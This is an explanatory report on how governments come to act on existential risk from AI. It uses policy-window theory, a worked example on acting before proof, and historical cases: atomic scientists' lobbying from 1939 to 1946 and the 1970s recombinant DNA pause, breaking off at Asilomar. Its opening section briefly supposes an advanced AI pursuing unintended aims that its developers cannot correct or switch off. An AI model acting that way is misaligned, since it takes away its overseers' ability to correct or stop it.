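# How governments are brought to work on existential risk from AI

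## How a government takes up a new risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could include a world in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them. Researchers who worry about these outcomes describe two main ways they could happen. People might use AI to do something catastrophic, such as building a biological weapon, or developers might lose control of a system that pursues unintended aims and be unable to correct it or switch it off. Most accounts of lost control involve superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases, and well-informed people disagree widely about how large it is.

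Most policymakers met the idea in a single sentence. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The statement was deliberately short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers thought that people found the most severe risks hard to talk about, and wanted to open up discussion. But its brevity left no room for a mechanism, a probability or a request that a minister could grant. It was also narrower than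 the full definition of existential risk, since it mentioned only extinction. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, gives the subject of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as risks of "human extinction or civilisational collapse", so two politicians who both accept "the risk" may have different things in mind.

### Who decides, and with how much time

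A policymaker is anyone with a part in government decisions. Ministers (in the United States, the president and the heads of departments) set priorities, announce positions and direct staff, within the budget and powers the legislature has granted. Officials write the options ministers choose from, draft detailed regulations and run any body the decision creates. Legislators pass laws, vote on budgets and question ministers in public. Staffers, who work for legislators and ministers, have no vote, but they largely control which papers their bosses see, and they often draft legislators' questions and the clauses of bills.

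How much any one political actor can do alone depends on the country. Cairney and Zahariadis point out in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016) that a US president may successfully raise an issue but fail to get a major change through Congress, while in Britain a single party can dominate both Parliament and the legislative process.

The people with the most power to decide on a subject tend to have the least time for it. A minister answers for a whole department. A legislator votes on everything from farm subsidies to defence, and a staffer may cover several of those subjects without training in any of them. An official may be able to spend most of a working week on one topic, but usually cannot make it a higher priority for the minister. As a result, Cairney and Zahariadis write, senior policymakers delegate the detail to civil servants, who consult interest groups, think tanks and other specialists,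 and everyone relies on a small number of sources because nobody can search for all the relevant information. Rios Rojas and colleagues accordingly advise academics to build ties with political advisers for short-term advocacy and with civil servants for the long term, and to start with a few Members of Parliament rather than approach many.

### Four results

Approaching a government about a risk can produce four results, which this report uses to assess every case that follows. The lightest is attention, which means that people in office spend time on the risk, in a briefing, a hearing or a question to a minister. A stated public position goes further, because it puts the government's view of the risk on record and critics can later hold the government to it. A legislator who signs a campaign's open statement commits only themselves, not the government. Capacity means staff, money and institutions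 inside government, such as a laboratory where government staff can test AI models. Binding rules are enforceable laws, regulations or treaty obligations.

A government can take one of these steps without taking the next. In the five months after the extinction statement appeared in 2023, the British government paid attention to the risk, took a position and promised an institution, but made no binding rule aimed at it. Soon after the statement, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he was "looking very carefully" at the matter (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). On 31 May, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch", since in March it had promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. On 26 October, Sunak quoted the statement in a speech and raised the possibility that humanity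 could lose control of AI, though only in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He also announced an AI safety institute, which The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) covered alongside the warning.

Political scientists have studied that gap for decades. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews work by Herweg and colleagues (2015), who distinguish an "agenda window", when advocates join a problem to a proposal, from a "decision window", when someone has to get the proposal adopted. Party numbers and veto powers matter in the decision window. Øvald (2024) adds that the agenda window produces only a commitment, not a finished proposal, so the work passes to different people, who build coalitions and bargain. An advocate who was good at getting a hearing may be of little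 use at that stage. A rule can also fail after it is adopted, when it has to be carried out.

Crediting a result to a particular campaign is harder than spotting the result. In their guide, Rios Rojas and colleagues define policy impact broadly, from a new bill in Parliament to new skills for the researcher. They also quote their own centre's claim that governments around the world had paid more attention to existential risk thanks to its research and lobbying. An organisation has an incentive to count generously in such a document. They acknowledge that impact is sometimes difficult to trace, and their checklist includes a better test, which is to ask what would have happened without the engagement.

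### Windows

The standard account of why governments act when they do comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) studied the US federal government. Kingdon described three separate processes, which he called streams, and rejected the idea that a policymaker notices a problem, officials work out the possible remedies and the policymaker picks the best. In the problem stream, some conditions but not others come to be seen as problems government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop and exchange proposals, often with no particular problem in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood.

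A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide, making action possible. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention can shift in days, but a proposal for major change may need years of what Kingdon called softening. During that time, specialists revise it until it looks technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to colleagues, the public and elected politicians. Someone who starts drafting when the window opens is therefore usually too late. Kingdon wrote that successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may pay sustained attention to a problem only once they know that a solution exists. By that standard the 2023 statement was incomplete, because it did a lot to draw attention to the problem but nothing to develop a solution.

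A problem often moves forward because of a focusing event, a sudden event that puts it at the top of a government's agenda. Kingdon wrote, in a passage quoted in *During Disaster* (2021), that problems need "a little push", and a crisis or disaster can supply one. Signé cites Birkland's finding (1998) that focusing events do not automatically open policy windows; much depends on whether the public already cares, whether the cause and the harm are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment. Existential risk poses a special difficulty because the catastrophe that would settle the argument would also leave nobody able to respond. Advocates therefore have to work with lesser events, such as an accident, a startling new model, or a warning from someone famous.

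The politics stream also filters out some concerns. Signé reports a study by Schiff (2024) of social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI drew legislators' attention when people discussed its economic side, but not when they discussed its ethical implications. If that holds more widely, public worry alone will not put extinction risk on a legislature's agenda.

A weakness of Kingdon's scheme is that one can always say after the event that the window was open. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 substantial applications of it between 2000 and 2014, 132 of them on the United States, and ask whether the concepts are precise enough to test or only a flexible metaphor. The scheme works better as a set of questions about whether there was a recognised problem, whether somebody had prepared a proposal, and whether the people in power had a motive to adopt it.

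### What makes advice usable

When a policy window is open, a policymaker still has to decide whose advice to take. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, start with one scientist advising one decision maker. The advice is useless unless it bears on a choice the decision maker faces. If a second scientist disagrees, the decision maker must also judge which of them to believe. If there are more decision makers with different interests, each will ask whether the process gave their concerns a fair hearing. Advice therefore has to be relevant to the decision ("salient"), credible, and fairly produced ("legitimate"). The group's evidence came from water management, farm research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. Its main published statement, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that science is more likely to influence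 action when it meets all three conditions.

Cash and colleagues argue that advice must reach a threshold of relevance, credibility and legitimacy, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment drew on a large scientific effort, but the treaty parties it was written for largely ignored it because it addressed questions they were not asking. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective. Advisers cannot simply maximise all three qualities, because working closely with officials makes advice more relevant but can make it look politically tainted, while keeping a distance to protect credibility risks answering the wrong question.

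A source's credibility is how far policymakers judge it to be competent, honest and independent. They mostly rely on indirect evidence, so a minister who cannot check the science looks at who took part. In October 2023, Sunak said leaders had to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of the risks (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*). The companies' signatures served as evidence of competence, but they also gave doubters a reason to question independence, since the companies stood to gain or lose money depending on what governments did next.

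Policymakers themselves may not think in these terms. Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, interviewed more than seventy of them, concluded that the three conditions mainly reflect scientists' views, and proposed other criteria, including timing. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Cash and colleagues already treat advice that arrives too early or too late as failing on relevance. But their cases concerned droughts and fish stocks, where forecasts can soon be checked and forecasters can build a track record, whereas advisers on human extinction have no such record.

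### Acting before the proof

It is hard to know when to act on any new technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the car's design and use, but nobody could have predicted smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Once everyone could see the harm, too much else depended on the car.

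Collingridge still saw ways to control technology. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling stress his remedies, chiefly keeping options open by avoiding reliance on any one technology and preferring many small units to a few huge ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. On this view, a good early decision is one whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply.

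Advocates of early action on AI also worry that proof may come only when correction is no longer possible. An example with invented numbers shows how this possibility can change a government's decision. Suppose that acting early costs 10, whether or not the danger is real. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is imaginary and 60 if it is real, because late repairs are expensive. If the chance of real danger is 10%, waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 60 = 6, and a sensible government waits. Now suppose that, where the danger is real, there is a 10% chance that proof arrives too late and the loss is 1,000. The expected cost of waiting becomes 0.1 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 15.4, which is more than the cost of acting early. With the other numbers unchanged, acting early has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of late proof is above about 4%.

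The example assumes that early action works perfectly, that its cost is known, and that a government should minimise average cost. A sceptic can dispute all three assumptions, and small changes to the inputs can reverse the result.

| Illustrative assumptions | Cost of acting early | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of danger, proof always in time | 10 | 6 |
| 10% chance of danger, 10% chance of late proof | 10 | 15.4 |
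| As above, but a 5% chance of danger | 10 | 7.7 |
| 10% chance of danger, 10% chance of late proof, early action works half the time | 17.7 | 15.4 |
| 1% chance of danger, 10% chance of late proof, late loss of 10,000 | 10 | 10.54 |

The fourth row probably gives sceptics their strongest argument. If early rules fail half the time, the government bears the cost of the rules and still faces half the expected cost of waiting. On these numbers, early action has to work about 65% of the time to be worthwhile. The last row shows a different problem. If the final loss is large enough, almost any probability justifies almost any expense, so whoever chooses the loss figure in effect decides the conclusion. A sceptic might also say that 10 is far too low a cost for early rules if they delay useful medicines or give a rival country the lead.

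Collingridge would have objected to the whole calculation. As Croy explains, Collingridge held that people deciding about a young technology know too little to assign probabilities, and should instead spend money on staying able to correct mistakes. Croy replies that nobody can say how much to spend on this without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, since they might be trivial. Croy thinks that for most technologies we know enough to make partial forecasts, and that these are worth improving. That seems right, and it favours early measures that are cheap and reversible. If a government could get the same protection for 3 instead of 10, the danger would need to be only about 2% likely. However, cheap measures seldom give the same protection, and experts still dispute whether probability estimates belong in AI policy at all. Rios Rojas and colleagues advise researchers who present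 such estimates to label them clearly as estimates, so that officials do not mistake them for the output of quantitative analysis.

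## Atomic scientists and their governments, 1939–1946

Physicists lobbied the American and British governments about nuclear weapons twice. Between 1939 and 1941 they asked for help finding out whether an atomic bomb was possible, so that Germany would not be the only country to have one. From 1944 some of them instead asked the same governments to hold back from using the bomb, or to share control of it. The first campaign led to a project that employed about 125,000 people at its peak, while the second achieved almost nothing until the war was over.

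### Trying to keep the idea quiet

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. If each split frees enough neutrons to split more than one further nucleus, the result is a growing chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of such a chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Katja Grace examined Szilard's career in a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on AI risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace could not tell whether Szilard meant the patent to hide the idea or to alert the military, but concluded that it did neither.

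After Hahn's discovery of fission, Szilard tried to persuade nuclear physicists to stop publishing. In the spring of 1939 leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, attributes his refusal to a letter sent to an American journal before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Joliot-Curie's group published in March and April, and by the end of April German officials had met in secret and started a project. Grace holds that the French publication led several powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes. Szilard, like the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975, could not compel anyone, and one refusal was enough to break the agreement.

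Szilard did better with individuals, and persuaded Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist then at Columbia University, to withhold measurements showing that graphite worked well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and came to depend on heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks Fermi's silence probably helped cause that dependence, but adds that Soviet physicists published good graphite figures in a prominent journal and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Grace also thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that it fell far behind for other reasons anyway.

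### A letter and $6,000

Physicists first approached the US government through the navy. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia arranged for Fermi to brief naval officers, who expressed interest and asked for further news. That July Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, went to see Albert Einstein, whose name any politician would recognise. Szilard drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August, which Einstein signed. The letter warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port (quoted in Lawrence Bush, *October 11*, 2015). Einstein also pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

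The letter took ten weeks to reach Roosevelt. Szilard's group had contacted the aviator Charles Lindbergh, who never replied, and then turned to Alexander Sachs, an economist and informal adviser to the president. Roosevelt's staff kept Sachs away because he was known as a talker, according to the University of Washington Information School. The outbreak of war delayed the letter further, as the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* records. Sachs met Roosevelt on 11 October and read the letter aloud. Eight days later Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, told Einstein that a board would "thoroughly investigate" the uranium question.

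This board, the Advisory Committee on Uranium, consisted of Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the army and navy. Szilard, Wigner and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, attended its first meeting on 21 October. Szilard (1939), in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, then proposed an experiment with about 100 tonnes of graphite and 10 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide, and admitted that nobody could forecast its success "with any degree of assurance". On 1 November the committee told Roosevelt that a bomb was a possibility and recommended buying materials. The army and navy supplied $6,000 in February 1940, and nine months later the physicists had spent little more than half of it.

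The committee preferred to go forward "a step or two at a time", in the words of the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. In June 1940 Roosevelt placed it under a new research body led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. Bush added more scientists but, in deference to the army and navy, excluded foreign-born ones from membership. The people who had asked for the committee could now advise it only as outsiders. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while one radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

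Briggs's committee had little to work with. Einstein had warned that a uranium bomb might be possible, and Szilard had proposed an experiment that might fail. Neither could tell an official how much uranium a bomb would need, what it would cost or whether it could be ready before the war ended. Without that information, paying for one more measurement was a defensible choice.

### Why a calculation moved officials

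Two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, supplied the missing figure, the critical mass, in March 1940. This is the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction, because in a smaller lump too many neutrons escape through the surface. In 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, had published an estimate of 44 tons for uranium, far too much for an aeroplane to carry. Frisch and Peierls instead considered pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, and fast neutrons, which would set off the whole reaction before the metal blew itself apart.

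To estimate the critical mass of uranium-235, Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, assumed that almost every collision splits a nucleus and frees 2.3 neutrons on average. From an assumed likelihood of collision, they calculated that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres before hitting a nucleus. The critical radius was 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 39 cubic centimetres and, at an assumed density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, weighs about 600 grams. They also estimated that a plant with 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of nearly pure uranium-235 a day, enough for a one-kilogram bomb every ten days.

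Frisch and Peierls wrote a second paper for readers with no training in physics. It explained that radioactive fallout would kill many civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. They argued that no shelter would protect against a German bomb and that the best reply was the threat of a similar one. They suggested that intelligence officers watch uranium purchases and the movements of one Munich chemist to try to find out whether Germany was working on a bomb. They named the critical mass as the main uncertainty and said that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle it, so an official who read the paper knew what to decide next and what result would show that the idea was wrong.

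The physicist Mark Oliphant passed the paper to Henry Tizard, who led the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard had a new committee set up under the physicist George Thomson. Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were refugees, but Thomson took them on as consultants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. The group, code-named MAUD, finished its report in July 1941. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" and now considered a bomb practicable. The report gave a design, a separation method, the cost of the plant and a date, with engineering estimates drawn from industrial firms.

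Most of the figures were wrong. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs roughly 50 kilograms to go critical, about eighty times the Birmingham estimate, chiefly because fast neutrons split uranium-235 far less readily than Frisch and Peierls had assumed. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges their critical mass far too low but their analysis "fundamentally sound". The MAUD Committee's estimates were closer for the bomb but far too low for the factory. The figures in the last column, which show what actually happened, are Ord's.

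| | Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 0.6 kg critical mass | about 11 kg per bomb | about 51 kg in the Hiroshima bomb, more than it needed |
| Explosive effect | 1,000 tons of dynamite | 1,800 tons of TNT | about 13,000 tons of TNT |
| Cost of plant | "not prohibitive" | £5 million ($20 million) | at least $870 million |
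| Timing | several months to separate the uranium, at best | material for a first bomb by the end of 1943 | first use in August 1945 |

Even the MAUD report needed people to press its case in Washington. Briggs filed his copy away without showing it to the American scientists. Oliphant flew over in the summer of 1941 to find out why nobody had replied, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence and others about the findings directly. Bush, who had seen a draft, took the British conclusions to Roosevelt in October, and Roosevelt agreed to a much larger effort. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the report's influence to its plans and to the standing of the scientists behind them. Bush also had two independent assessments that reached similar conclusions, because the American academy committee reviewing the same question had not seen the British report. The United States had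 spent about $15 million by late 1942, and it spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three years.

The historian Alex Wellerstein concludes that without Einstein's letter the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time, since the decisive push came from Britain. Grace likewise found no sign that the Uranium Committee caused the later acceleration. Britain was already at war when its committee began work and the United States was not, so comparing the two does not cleanly separate the effect of warnings from the effect of calculations. But Washington changed course after the British estimates arrived and before the attack on Pearl Harbor, which suggests that the estimates mattered in their own right. They were persuasive partly because they were too low, and nobody knows whether ministers would have backed the scheme in 1941 if Thomson's group had priced the plant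 at forty times its figure.

### Three attempts at restraint

When Roosevelt approved the larger effort, he limited discussion of policy to six people: himself, the vice-president, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff, Bush, and the chemist James Conant, who was Bush's deputy. Bush told the other scientists to leave policy alone. Anyone else who later wanted to influence how the government used the bomb had to get around that rule.

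The Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to persuade Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and to offer the Soviets a part in international control, in order to prevent an arms race. An intermediary took the idea to Roosevelt, who seemed sympathetic, and Bohr met Churchill in London in May 1944. Churchill spent much of the meeting arguing with his own scientific adviser and rejected any concession to the Soviets. Ord writes that Bohr had convinced Roosevelt, but Roosevelt did not stay convinced. In September he and Churchill agreed in writing to keep the bomb secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

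Bohr was asking Churchill to give up a monopoly in exchange for goodwill from Stalin, and because the project was secret, he could not appeal to the public. Sir John Anderson, the chancellor of the exchequer and the minister responsible for the British atomic project, had also urged Churchill that spring to consider telling the Soviets, but Churchill had refused. Neither Bohr nor Churchill knew that Soviet spies had already obtained much of the information, which meant openness would have given away less than Churchill supposed. Ord does not claim to know whether Stalin would have accepted the offer.

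James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, chaired a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard. In a report finished on 11 June 1945, they argued that other countries would build their own bombs within years and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of observers from many countries.

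The Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war on the bomb, had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use it against Japan without warning. The committee asked its scientific panel (Lawrence, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer) whether a harmless demonstration could make Japan surrender. On 16 June the panel replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. It also advised telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and said it had no special competence on political questions.

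The Franck group's report came ten days late, and the panel answered a different question. The group had asked how to avoid an arms race over the following decade, while the officials wanted to know how to end a war that summer. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the report had competent authors but little relevance to the choice as the officials understood it. The four panel members had better access to the government than anyone in Chicago, and they used it to tell the government that its plan had no good alternative.

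Szilard's last attempt was a petition to President Harry Truman, dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first test explosion. Szilard and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them, and to weigh the danger of an arms race. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people at Oak Ridge, where the project separated its uranium, were willing to sign before the military stopped the petition as a security risk. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, liked the idea but thought the military had made its decision long before.

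Truman never saw Szilard's petition. Ord blames James Byrnes, the secretary of state, but the more usual account is that Szilard sent it through official channels, where General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held it until 1 August. The order to drop the bombs had gone out on 25 July. Byrnes had already indicated the resistance the petition would face when he told Szilard in May that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

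### The fight in Congress

The scientists' one real success came after the atomic bomb became public knowledge. On 3 October 1945, two members of Congress, Andrew May and Edwin Johnson, introduced a bill to govern atomic energy in peacetime, written largely in the War Department. It would have created a part-time commission on which serving military officers could sit, and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. May's committee in the House of Representatives planned only one day of hearings on it.

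Younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos believed the bill would put their field under military control, and they went to Washington to stop it. Their best-known colleagues, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, at first supported it. The younger scientists briefed legislators, gave talks, courted reporters and combined their local associations into a national federation. The House committee reopened its hearings for a day, and the bill stalled. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator who chaired a new committee on atomic energy, took on the physicist Edward Condon as an adviser and in December introduced a rival bill for full civilian control.

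After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, senators added a military liaison committee and stricter secrecy to McMahon's bill. Truman signed the bill as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Act put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge of the American nuclear programme and cut off most sharing of nuclear information with Britain.

The campaign against the May–Johnson bill was the only one of the scientists' efforts since 1944 to produce a binding rule. By then they could speak openly about much of their work, and almost nobody else could explain the bomb to a legislator. They also had a specific bill to defeat and a senator offering an alternative. Some of Truman's own officials opposed the bill too, because it gave the president so little control. The resulting law settled who would run the bomb programme at home, but it did nothing about the arms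 race that Bohr and Franck had feared. The American plan for international control, presented to the United Nations in June 1946, failed.

### Did the warnings start a race?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, argues in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that Szilard and the other émigrés persuaded the United States to race Germany for the bomb when Germany was not racing. In June 1942 Germany decided against a full bomb project, because its experts thought a bomb would come too late and the materials and workers were needed elsewhere. On this view, the scientists' main effect was that nuclear weapons arrived earlier, perhaps by a decade, during the worst years of Stalin's rule.

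Belfield pairs this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, worked seventy-hour weeks because secret estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961. A new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. Belfield worries that AI researchers will talk themselves into a similar race, most likely against China.

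The charge fits Frisch and Peierls better than Szilard. Germany began its project before Einstein signed Szilard's letter, and if Wellerstein and Grace are right, the letter did little to speed up the American one. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum warned about Germany and led to the MAUD report, which in turn led to the Manhattan Project. The report also helped the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviets, passed Moscow a summary of it in September 1941, at about the time American scientists were learning of it. Ord reports estimates that espionage as a whole saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

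Even so, the scientists had good reason to give the warning. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein 2015) confirms that fear of a Nazi weapon was the first motive in both countries, and in 1939 that fear was reasonable. Germans had discovered fission, and Germany controlled uranium mines. It also had the industrial capacity, since by Ord's account it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude that a German uranium bomb was out of reach, but that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible if an aggressive project had begun by about mid-1940. Nobody in Birmingham could have ruled that out in March 1940. One reader of Belfield's essay objected that it judged the scientists with hindsight, and Belfield agreed that acting in 1939–42 was defensible.

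The Allies' limited effort to check afterwards seems harder to defend. Frisch and Peierls had suggested what to look for, yet Ord finds that the Allies did surprisingly little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings of June 1944. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had judged a bomb unlikely to succeed by the end of 1942, while American scientists went on fearing one. When the state of the German programme became clear in late 1944, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the only scientist to resign over it.

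Other readers pointed out that Belfield's two cases cannot show that most races are mistaken, and Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale, not a count of such races. American officials also made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union, expecting its first bomb to take ten years when it took four. The case supports a smaller rule, that anyone who warns a government about a rival should also press it to keep checking what the rival is doing.

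### Access without influence

Writers also conclude from these years that scientists who join a government project gain access but lose their say over how the government uses the result. Belfield advises experts not to give up their power too easily. The wartime record mostly supports this conclusion. Before 1942 the government could not start a bomb project without the physicists. By the summer of 1945 the bomb was nearly finished, so their refusal would have changed little, and Groves could sideline or dismiss those who objected.

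But Bush and Conant were insiders too, and they kept their influence, with seats on both Roosevelt's policy group and the Interim Committee. Unlike the laboratory scientists, who had only technical jobs, they had political authority. Staying outside did not help by itself either, since Bohr had no official power and failed to change policy. Ord thinks Roosevelt should have commissioned policy advice from the scientists while making clear that the government need not follow it. Officials would then have heard their fears about an arms race before June 1945, though they might still have ignored them. To get more than a hearing, the scientists would have had to bargain in 1940 or 1941, when they were indispensable, but most of them were thinking about Hitler at that point.

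## Recombinant DNA: scientists propose their own rules, 1973–1978

In July 1974 eleven American biologists promised to stop doing certain experiments and publicly asked scientists everywhere to do the same. Everyone complied. Within two years the US government had issued safety rules based largely on the scientists' own proposals. The biologists were asking for restraint in work that only they and their colleagues could do, whereas the Franck Report had asked officials to hold back a weapon that was nearly finished.

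### What gene splicing made possible

Bacteria make proteins called restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular points. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, found that one of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA cut with it will join, even if they come from different species. A biologist could now splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copied the gene each time it divided. DNA spliced this way is called recombinant DNA. Earlier methods had required many enzymes and rare skill. The new one let biologists study genes from almost any organism, and raised the prospect of bacteria that made drugs such as insulin.

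Biologists usually did this work with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). Some strains live in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease, so biologists feared they might accidentally create germs that resisted antibiotics, made toxins or spread cancer. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to warn that putting such DNA into *E. coli* would be dangerous. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that step.

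Nobody had much evidence on whether the research was dangerous. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a conference in January 1973 at which experts reviewed the known viruses and found no proof that any of them caused cancer in people. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available records showed no change in their cancer rates, though there had been no thorough study yet. Recombinant organisms were harder to judge, because people feared the very experiments that could show whether they were dangerous.

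### The Berg letter

Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described the new splicing method in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. The next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to set up a committee on the hazards. A smaller majority voted to publish the request, which appeared in *Science* that September. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recalls that the academy was slow to respond and that Berg telephoned him and a few others to put a group together (Baltimore 2022).

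Seven scientists met at MIT on 17 April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), usually known as the Berg letter, was published in July, signed by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight others. It asked scientists to defer experiments that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or new toxin genes, and experiments that linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself in bacteria. It also urged caution about splicing in animal DNA. It asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to create an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

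Specific people could grant these requests. A laboratory head could tell at once whether an experiment was on the list, and the NIH director could set up a committee without waiting for Congress. The authors also kept the list short, partly so that other scientists would accept it.

Szilard's attempt to stop publication in 1939 had failed, but this pause held because the biologists were asking for a few months' delay in peacetime, with a meeting already planned to end it. They also had the support of the academy and the journals. Cheating would have brought little reward, since biologists earn credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed the breach.

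### Four days at Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the guests, about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until the meeting ended. Baltimore opened by telling the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. He also ruled out discussion of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people.

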